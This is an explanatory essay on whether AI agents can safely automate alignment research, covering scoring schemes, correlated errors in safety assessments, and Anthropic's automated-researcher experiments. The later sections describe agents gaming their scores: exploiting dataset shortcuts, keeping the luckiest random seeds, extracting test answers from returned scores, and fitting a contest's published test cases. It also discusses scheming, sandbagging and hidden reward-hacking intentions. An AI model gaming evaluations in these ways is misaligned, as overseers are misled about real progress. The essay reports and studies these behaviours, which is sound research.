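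The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported this work but doesn't expect it to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. The guarantees become weaker as these allowances add up. ARC prefers what it calls a heuristic explanation, which is based on assuming no hidden structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but one in ten is the sensible estimate without evidence of a pattern.

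ARC scores such an explanation in bits, the unit of information theory, by adding up what remains surprising:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}$$

The first term charges for every detail that the explanation takes as given. The second charges for whatever the explanation leaves to chance.

ARC works through a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. It has 256 possible inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the behaviour costs 256 bits. If somebody points out that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, the total falls to

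$$1+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}\approx107\text{ bits}$$

The one bit is for noticing that the gate is an OR gate and not an AND gate. Noticing a partial pattern in the circuit's NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. But that pattern and the one in the AND and OR gates together show that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true". This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no uncertainty about the output.

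The score also handles memorised facts sensibly. A long table may be the best available explanation of a network that stores unrelated facts, but if the network uses a general rule instead, stating the rule should take fewer bits than listing the facts.

A weakness is that the number of bits assigned to a detail depends on which alternatives one considers. The OR gate counted as one bit because ARC assumed that each gate was either AND or OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would have counted as two. This hardly matters for a toy circuit, but nobody has settled what the alternatives should be for a large trained network, and an agent optimising the score could look for alternatives that lower the bit count of its own explanation.

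Pfau sees compression as an alternative to his held-out tasks, with the advantage that one general score could compare very different methods. He thinks the tasks are more likely to work because they need no theoretical breakthrough and only have to reward useful methods in practice.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC has since found a target that is closer to Pfau's. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the organization's aim in 2025 as estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Averaging a network's outputs on $n$ random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $n$. ARC wants to match that error in the time the $n$ runs would take, by reasoning from the network's structure instead of a sample.

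The method could help most with rare events. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about $10^{-18}$. According to ARC, sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this probability, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

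An explanation could pass this test by containing the average. ARC therefore asks for estimates across many randomly chosen contexts, so that the explanation has to help with questions whose answers it doesn't list. This serves much the same purpose as Pfau's held-out tasks. ARC also accepts that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since it is looking for an understanding that an algorithm can use.

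Results so far cover simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which has organised a contest with ARC to improve on it. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers of 256 units each, and scores entries by squared error under a limit on computation.

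ARC encourages contestants to use language models, partly because it now thinks agents could make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score. It also warns that the program that counts computation is "definitely hackable". One contestant, who left almost all the research to language models, noticed a suspiciously sudden improvement and asked another model to check it. The first model had fitted its method to the published test cases.

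That contestant's entry ended up relying on sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it. In a part of the write-up that Claude wrote, the best purely analytic method has about 17 times the error of the sampling-based one. This is only one entry, and that part of the write-up comes with a warning to treat its figures as unverified. But it illustrates how a score for accurate predictions that use little compute rewards whatever predicts best, whether or not that involves understanding the network.

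In the long run, ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would then no longer be independent evidence in Leike's sense, so ARC needs an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower the estimate. Even with a perfect estimator, something has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In ARC's simplified scheme, a group of AI models decides, and ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them.

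### What the search might find

Pfau gives his credence in five outcomes, depending on where progress would stall for a year after the first successes.

| Outcome of the search | Pfau's credence |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts that people can match to their own | 5% |
| General structures, such as improved versions of features and circuits, that explain much of the network's performance but leave a gap worth about a factor of ten in compute | 35% |
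| A collection of tools for particular tasks, with no systematic account of the network | 25% |
| Better optimisation methods that treat the model as a black box and outperform interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

He thinks a full translation would almost solve alignment, but the two outcomes that give a general account of the network have a combined probability of only 40%. He expects the other outcomes to help with control (safeguards that should work even against a model with bad intentions), but is less sure how much they would help with alignment. He also suggests that a compression score, which penalizes longer representations, could steer the search away from task-specific tools and black-box methods, so the two ways of scoring could work together.

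The general structures would be more useful the more closely a safety question resembles the tasks in the search. Pfau is fairly hopeful about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A method that estimates the best performance anyone could get out of a model has to find the structures behind the model's abilities, and those structures should also help distinguish deliberate from ordinary failure.

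He is less hopeful about scheming. Suppose the model has a goal that it would pursue over a period ten times longer than any input in the training tasks. The method could predict the model well on all of those tasks without representing the goal. If so, a clean result would not rule out such a goal.

Some alignment research doesn't fit the scheme. Corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is still partly a conceptual problem. Researchers are working out what the word should mean, so they can't define a score in advance. Pfau says the same of power-seeking, and thinks it would be unjustified to assume that agents will automate such work on the same schedule as research that can be scored. A 2026 paper by Bowkis, Pfau and colleagues focuses mainly on this kind of work.

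### When agents could do it

Pfau estimates that open-ended interpretability research, including the development of new paradigms, requires agents that can handle tasks that would take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, or one week to about six months of full-time work. Assuming that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, he gives a 66% confidence interval of 2027 to 2030 for automating this research.

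His assumption comes from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but notes that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. That is the latest firm figure, and later models may well do better.

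Going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings, and reaching 1,000 takes about six. At Pfau's rates, counting from METR's evaluation of the model in March 2026, systems would reach 40 hours between July 2026 and February 2027, and 1,000 hours between late 2027 and spring 2030. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, systems would reach 1,000 hours around March 2028. Pfau's forecast therefore still looks reasonable, and it may have been too cautious if new paradigms need only 40-hour tasks.

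These dates are about the agents' general ability, and a model that succeeds on half of METR's tasks may do worse at inventing a new way to study networks. The estimate of 40 to 1,000 hours is also uncertain. Pfau notes that the requirement would be lower if researchers could have done parts of a project in parallel, because only the longest sequence of dependent steps should count. Someone also still has to build the prediction tasks.

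The timing matters to Pfau because he wants developers to use automated interpretability to build stronger safeguards for later AI systems. They can do this if it arrives while behavioural safeguards are still enough to control the current ones.

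## Automating in stages, and the objection that errors would go unnoticed

Pfau's scheme covers only research that a program can score. To cover the rest, a laboratory could automate the most easily checked research first, then have the automated researchers develop better ways of checking everything else. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for this order, starting from the different ways people judge research.

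### Scores, experiments and arguments

Some research is judged mainly by whether a number improves. Carlsmith's standard example is how well a language model predicts text from the internet. Research on making AI more capable has many such numbers, and alignment research has some too, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users.

Most science needs more judgement than that. Reviewers in biology or physics ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and which experiment would test it. They still often agree, because experiments rule out bad ideas and other people can check the mathematics. Carlsmith calls this "normal science" and places much of alignment research in it. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it kept reward hacking but hid its intentions. Alignment researchers also have better access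 to their subject than most scientists, and their experiments run faster.

The rest is "conceptual research", which people can only judge by thinking and arguing about it. This includes most philosophy and speculation about the future. It also includes some parts of alignment research, such as attempts to define agency, descriptions of threats that nobody can yet test for, and the overall argument that a system is safe. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record of judging such work, because disagreements about it are much harder to resolve than those in the experimental sciences.

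These labels describe how research can be checked, regardless of the kind of thinking it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. An idea can also change category. Researchers proposed several scalable oversight methods before they could usefully test them, but can now run the experiments.

One reader of the essay thought this underrated the role of concepts in ordinary science. The reader had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, roughly one millisecond and roughly ten. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure again. The likely explanation was that one team had instead measured how fast the chemical left the gap between cells, but somebody has to think of that before anyone can test it. Carlsmith replied that experiments could probably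 settle the question once someone had raised it. That is true, but experiments can only settle objections that somebody raises. Like the bug-finding assistant, an AI reviewer may overlook something and report that nothing is missing.

### Judging the output or the process

As with the string theory textbook, people can judge a piece of research or the process that produced it. In practice they combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective whose suspect has a detailed and consistent alibi. The alibi is good evidence because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, but it would be very weak evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. So how much a reviewer can learn from a piece of work depends on what she knows about its author.

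People can judge the output by reading it themselves or by using scalable oversight, such as having AI systems split the work into smaller questions or debate its weak points. Carlsmith leaves open how much scalable oversight can help. He doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could listen to AIs debate it. But the first automated researchers only have to match top human experts, so the gap in expertise between them and their reviewers would be much smaller.

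To judge the process, people have to find out whether an AI that does good work where they can check it also does good work where they can't. Suppose they can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train a model on problems of difficulty one and test it on difficulty two, as evidence about how it would do on difficulty three. Interpretability could also help, because a tool that revealed what a model was trying to do would give people a reason to trust work they couldn't assess directly.

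### Testable research first

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research to the level of top human experts, then using a great deal of it to improve both kinds of evaluation. Agents could test oversight methods in fields where the experimenters know the answer but the participants don't. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help, and the experimenters would see which oversight methods led the physicists to the right answer.

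Conceptual work has fewer known answers, but Carlsmith suggests some substitutes. Philosophers disagree about the big questions but often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, so experimenters could test whether an oversight method reproduces those narrower judgments. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and see whether AI helps people find the mistakes. Or they could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends, or even build a simulated society and ask the model what will happen in it next.

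The plan can look circular because automating conceptual research seems to require conceptual research. Carlsmith answers that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He concedes that the safety case for the first automated researcher (the argument that it is safe to use) is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

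He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to cure cancer face many of the same evaluation problems and will work to solve them. But this help has limits. If an agent's error ruins an attempt to train a more capable model, the developers can start again, but an error in a safety case might leave them with no second chance. Companies may also automate biology too late for its lessons to be useful.

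A reader of the essay took this comparison further, arguing that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures, such as revenue from AI and, later, the production of chips and electricity, while alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, no matter how much effort goes into alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this is very possible, and that norms or laws to hold capabilities back would probably have an important role. Revenue couldn't serve as a measure of alignment, because a model that behaves well wherever customers can see it will sell whether or not it is safe.

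### Passing a test still needs an argument

Even when agents do research that experiments can test, people still have to do part of the work. In *Automation collapse* (2024), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute compare three levels of automation.

| Who designs the safety method | What people check | What their confidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People, with AI systems filling in details | That the details can't undermine the design | Their own argument for the design |
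| AI systems | The results of experiments on the trained models | An argument that the experiments would expose an unsafe model |
| AI systems | The method and the reasoning behind it, as well as the results | Their understanding of that reasoning |

Irving and colleagues argue that people who check only the results end up doing the same work as people who design the method themselves. Suppose an agent tries thousands of training methods and reports one whose models pass every honesty test. Before relying on it, people need a reason to believe that a dishonest model would have failed. They could study the method until they understand why it works, but then they are no longer relying on results alone. Otherwise they have to argue that the agent, its research environment and the tests would together expose any unsafe model. Anyone who can make that argument has in effect designed a safety method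 and left the details to the agent.

A laboratory might answer that its tests are imperfect but good enough, because the agent hasn't optimised against them very hard. It would still have to explain why that amount of optimisation is safe. A commenter on the essay made the more general point that if people learn about a process by running it and observing its output, they also need to know why those observations would reveal the property they care about.

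Irving and colleagues don't oppose automation of this kind, which could make progress much faster. They want people to write the argument before the agents start, and to ask whether a simpler arrangement would be enough. For example, developers could train one model to find inputs that make another misbehave, instead of letting a research agent construct its own tests. The simpler arrangement is easier for people to analyse, and it may also work with weaker models, which are less likely to be misaligned.

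Checking the agents' reasoning as well as their results avoids the collapse, but it is hard. Suppose an agent rewords a harmless request until a model misbehaves, then reports that it caught the model misbehaving. The misbehaviour is real, but it may be poor evidence that the model has bad intentions. To judge this, a reviewer has to understand how the agent searched and how likely such a prompt is in ordinary use.

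Carlsmith's experiments on oversight need a similar argument. Even if physicists can reproduce string theory results with a certain method, someone still has to explain why the method would also work on a safety case.

### How an overall assessment could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving and Pfau, apply this worry to a whole programme of automated research that appears to succeed. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents, which is a separate risk, and the case in which researchers know they have found no way to align the next model.

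Such a programme ends in an overall safety assessment of the next model. Developers will deploy the model only if the estimated risk is low, and that decision is justified only if the estimate is calibrated. Calibration here means that if they deployed a hundred models, each with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one would be a schemer.

Getting from experiments to that number requires two tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider especially hard to supervise. The first is measuring the right thing. Researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and deliberately misaligned test models, and then judge how relevant the results are. The second is combining evidence from studies that may share mistakes.

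Scientists have a mixed record on judgements like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, the supposed medium for light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, while fields with weaker tests, such as psychology, correct themselves less well. In alignment, people could discover a mistaken assessment by deploying a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to get these judgements right without relying on later correction.

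Human researchers make such errors too, but the paper gives five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot. Training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as an agent that might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce so much that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between studies become harder to trace. Later systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow. And because copies of one model share weights and training data, their errors may coincide more often than those of different people.

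Of these reasons, shared errors are the hardest to dismiss, because researchers have measured them in current models and they can make the final estimate badly wrong. A laboratory can reduce the volume of work by asking for less of it, and the concern that AI will produce arguments humans can't understand is a prediction about future systems.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

An invented example shows how large the damage can be. Ten studies look for scheming in a new model. If the model is safe, each study reports "no scheming" with probability 0.9. If it schemes, each study still reports "no scheming" with probability 0.3. Before the studies, people thought the model equally likely to be safe or scheming, and all ten studies now report "no scheming". If the studies err independently, each report divides the odds of scheming by three:

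$$\frac{P(\text{schemes}\mid\text{ten reports})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{ten reports})}=\left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{59{,}049}$$

The chance of scheming is then about 0.0017%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how a scheming model would behave, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false. If it is false, the studies can't detect scheming, and each reports "no scheming" with probability 0.9 whether or not the model schemes. The odds become

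$$\frac{0.9\times0.3^{10}+0.1\times0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10}}\approx0.1$$

where the 0.9 and 0.1 that begin the two terms are the chances that the assumption is true or false. The chance of scheming is now about 9%, more than 5,000 times as high as before. More studies of the same kind barely change it:

| Studies that report "no scheming" | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
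|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

An eleventh study that relied on the assumption would lower the chance by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An equally good study that didn't rely on it would lower the chance to about 3%. If researchers could instead become 99% sure of the assumption, the chance would fall to about 1%. But the ten reports raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%, because if it is false, the reports come out clean even when the model schemes.

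With enough studies, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, and people would have to arrive at that figure through the kind of fuzzy judgement they find difficult.

One reader of the paper expected people to cope by trusting AI research less. After noticing some bad work, they would be suspicious of all of it and change their minds only as much as they would for far fewer human papers. The main harm would then be lost productivity. This seems a fair prediction of how people would behave, but discounting each study individually doesn't solve the problem. If people let each study divide the odds by 1.5 instead of three, ten studies would still bring the chance of scheming down to 1.7%, and fifty would make it negligible. They would have to discount the studies as a group, which requires knowing what the studies have in common.

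The correlation between errors in different studies can change over time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it wouldn't fails at once. A commenter compared the problem to the pricing of credit before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations from years in which house prices had only risen.

### How often models make the same mistakes

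*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models across three datasets. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. People would probably match more often than that too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

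The overlap can be large enough that a majority vote does worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

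Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges, which is closer to the work of a reviewer. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers. The researchers then calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated, where 0 is what independent errors would give and 1 means that the judges always err together. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

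$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, any number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

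Using judges from several companies did not help much in this test. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Frontier judges and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges therefore doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But it raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached together. A laboratory that wants independent checkers may have to accept some that are less accurate.

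Wrong labels could explain part of these figures, since good judges will all be marked wrong on a question whose label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this on the ten small-model judges by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. Wrong labels would matter more for the frontier judges, because those judges make so few errors of their own.

Correlations between pairs of checkers also don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all errors, and any two of them miss errors independently of each other. If all three were fully independent, they would all miss an eighth of the errors. But with the same pairwise correlations, they could all miss a quarter, if every error escaped either one reviewer or all three, or they could never all miss the same error, if every error escaped either two reviewers or none.

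*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a 2026 company preprint by Josef Chen (not the Chen of the AAR study), reports a gap of this kind among 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few faulty answer keys among those problems would lower the figure. Still, the result supports Bowkis and colleagues' warning that a group of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them seem to.

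Unlike these tests, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares AI errors with human ones. It studies forecasting, which resembles safety assessment in that nobody knows the answer yet. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, and GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the result fits the claim that errors become less independent when a group of AIs replaces a group of people. The size of this effect in reviewing alignment research is unknown, because all these measurements come from other tasks.

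### Why training and oversight do not yet solve the problem

If people can't judge a task reliably, their feedback won't teach agents to do it well. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives, neither of which is ready.

A laboratory could train agents on a related task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, if it wants an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, it might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent could learn a lot about models this way, but if the existing tests measure something other than honesty, it will learn to predict that instead. People also can't tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiments, and the related task was needed because they can't. Carlsmith's physics problems have the same problem, because every step that people can check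 is below the level they are worried about. A good theory of how models generalise would solve it, and agents might help to develop one.

Scalable oversight would instead let people judge the task in smaller pieces. In a debate, one AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person may only have to judge the step the AIs dispute. This suits a deductive argument, which fails if any step is false. But some pieces of a safety assessment, such as how relevant each experiment is, remain fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

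Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers to the separate pieces when those answers are uncertain and correlated. In the example of the ten studies, every study may be correct and properly hedged, and the mistake is treating them as independent. An AI critic could help a great deal by pointing out that all ten rely on one assumption, but the person would still have to decide how likely that assumption is to be false.

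### Ways to reduce the burden on judgement

A laboratory could give agents only problems that already have good benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten kinds of misbehaviour. People would then choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment, much as in the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe. This avoids asking agents for judgement they may lack, but people still have to decide what the benchmark results imply about a new model. Even work that seems well defined involves small decisions that affect the answer. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

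An engineer who tests physical AI systems suggested a way to make one part of the assessment more measurable. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, count how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds of situations they left off the list. Alignment researchers could do the same. The engineer accepted that this wouldn't help with correlated evidence or with judging whether a test is relevant to alignment at all.

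Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what the field had learned. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would be the new studies' score. Pfau would score an interpretability method similarly. People could read everything that remained, and they would have fewer links between studies to work out. Asking an agent to pick the most important papers would also save reading, but people would have to trust its choice.

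However, the score rewards agreement with the original research. Suppose an agent compressed the ten studies on scheming into one that relied on the same assumption and reached the same conclusion. A reader of that study would predict all ten results correctly, so the study would get the highest score whether or not the assumption was true. Compression could still help if it made the assumption easier for a person to notice and test.

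Researchers can also test agents on problems that people have already solved. If a project finished after a model's training data ends, the model can't have read the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from partway through such a project and comparing its work from that point with the human team's. They also suggest having non-experts use AI help on questions that experts can answer, and testing whether agents can forecast groups of events that depend on one another. That last test targets the mistake in the ten-study example.

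These tests are the most direct reply, because they measure whether agents get fuzzy questions right. But they need many cases. An agent that succeeded on all of 20 solved problems could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The cases are also problems that people managed to solve, so they may leave out the ones where human judgement goes most badly wrong. Researchers can find more cases by testing older models, whose training data ends earlier, but those models would be weaker agents than the ones they plan to rely on.

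## Do scores stay meaningful when AI researchers optimise them?

If a laboratory gives its agents only problems with good benchmarks, nobody has to trust the agents' judgement on fuzzy questions. But the agents then spend all their time trying to raise a number, which may stop measuring what people care about. Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers, from April and August 2026, test this arrangement. The agents optimised a single score in the April study, and several benchmarks at once, under many more checks, in the August study.

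### Nine agents and one score

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the weak-teacher problem. The teacher was a small Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. The agents never saw the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR measures what share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model a method closes.

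Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. To see how large the difference is, suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the fully supervised model gets 80%. The two results would then be

$$60+0.23\times20=64.6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad60+0.97\times20=79.4\%$$

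The human baseline isn't very demanding, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents' 800 hours and the researchers' seven days would cost about the same. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in the August study, the $18,000 spent on the agents would buy 120 hours of human work, about what two people do in seven eight-hour days.

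Wen and colleagues also say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them themselves. This supports Leike's premise that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for methods that a server can score and experts can still understand.

### How the agents got round the score

Wen and colleagues tried to make the datasets hard to game. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the answer from how hard the question looked, but the agents found other ways to game the datasets.

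Some were shortcuts in the data. Besides picking the most common answer in mathematics, agents worked out which language model had probably written each program and how often that model's programs were correct. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the right answer without the weak teacher or the strong model. In these cases the predictions were accurate, but the PGR no longer measured how well a weak model can supervise a strong one.

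Agents also inflated the PGR itself. They trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. They also used changes in the returned score to work out the correct answers to the test questions they were least sure about, five at a time. Suppose the fully supervised model answers 100 more test questions correctly than the weak teacher. An agent that learned five answers, half of which it would have guessed anyway, would gain 2.5 questions, or 0.025 of PGR. That is more than half the 0.04 gap between the record and another of the agents' leading methods, which scored 0.93.

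The researchers predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks.

A common defence is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. For mathematics, Wen and colleagues trained on one collection of problems and tested on others from the AIME, an American competition. Some of the shortcuts passed this test. An out-of-distribution test can catch methods that depend on a quirk of the training data, but it misses shortcuts that work for the whole type of task. Picking the most common answer, for example, can work on almost any set of mathematics problems.

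Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They had also chosen the chat data for the main search because it resisted hacking better than the mathematics and coding data. But they could disqualify only the hacks they noticed. The agents could also query the test set as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this effectively turned it into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. So the 0.97 partly measures how well the agents had fitted that test set.

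### How well the gains transferred

A better test is to try the finished methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Wen and colleagues did this with two of the methods, adjusting their settings but not their design.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat data | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made the result worse |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, and those guesses were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Although these results come from only one pair of small models, they are more convincing than the 0.97, because the agents developed both methods on chat data and couldn't have built in a shortcut that only worked for mathematics or code.

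Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the top-performing methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The report is the better source because it describes the method in detail.

The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be correct, partly by checking whether the strong model already prefers the same reply. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels, uses the trained model to make better estimates, and trains again. On Sonnet 4 this improved results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model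 answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results then "vanished in production". That is a little strong, since nobody tried the 0.97 method in production, and the method they did try got one early trial. But that trial was the only test under the conditions in which Anthropic would use such a method. Wen and colleagues conclude more modestly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they started with, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

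### Several benchmarks instead of one

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or tool result the model is reading). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score for that failure was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark.

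The choice of mean matters. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.9\times0.9\times0.1}\approx0.43$$

If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the ordinary average is still 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent scored by the geometric mean gains little from perfecting a trick that works on only one benchmark.

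The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also tested how much this depended on using several benchmarks. They let one team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

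A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on its team's benchmark in one team, 24% in another and 79% in the third. But on the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, the average change from the untrained model was close to zero for all three teams.

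This is the clearest evidence in either study that a single score can lose its meaning when agents optimise it, even without cheating. The agents looked for whatever raised the score, and when they had only one benchmark, what worked was mostly specific to it. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will lead to methods that generalise.

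### A hidden benchmark and an audit

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid the identity of one benchmark, but not its existence, from the agents. The top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The hidden benchmarks had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. A model that lies under pressure and a model that lies when instructed to may need different fixes, so Chen and colleagues wouldn't use one to test a fix for the other. Some hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used other text-adventure games from the same benchmark. For privacy violations, it used the part of a benchmark on European data protection law, while the agents worked on other parts. Success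 on such a test shows that a method works beyond the examples the agents optimised, but it doesn't show that the method would fix a related problem nobody had thought to measure.

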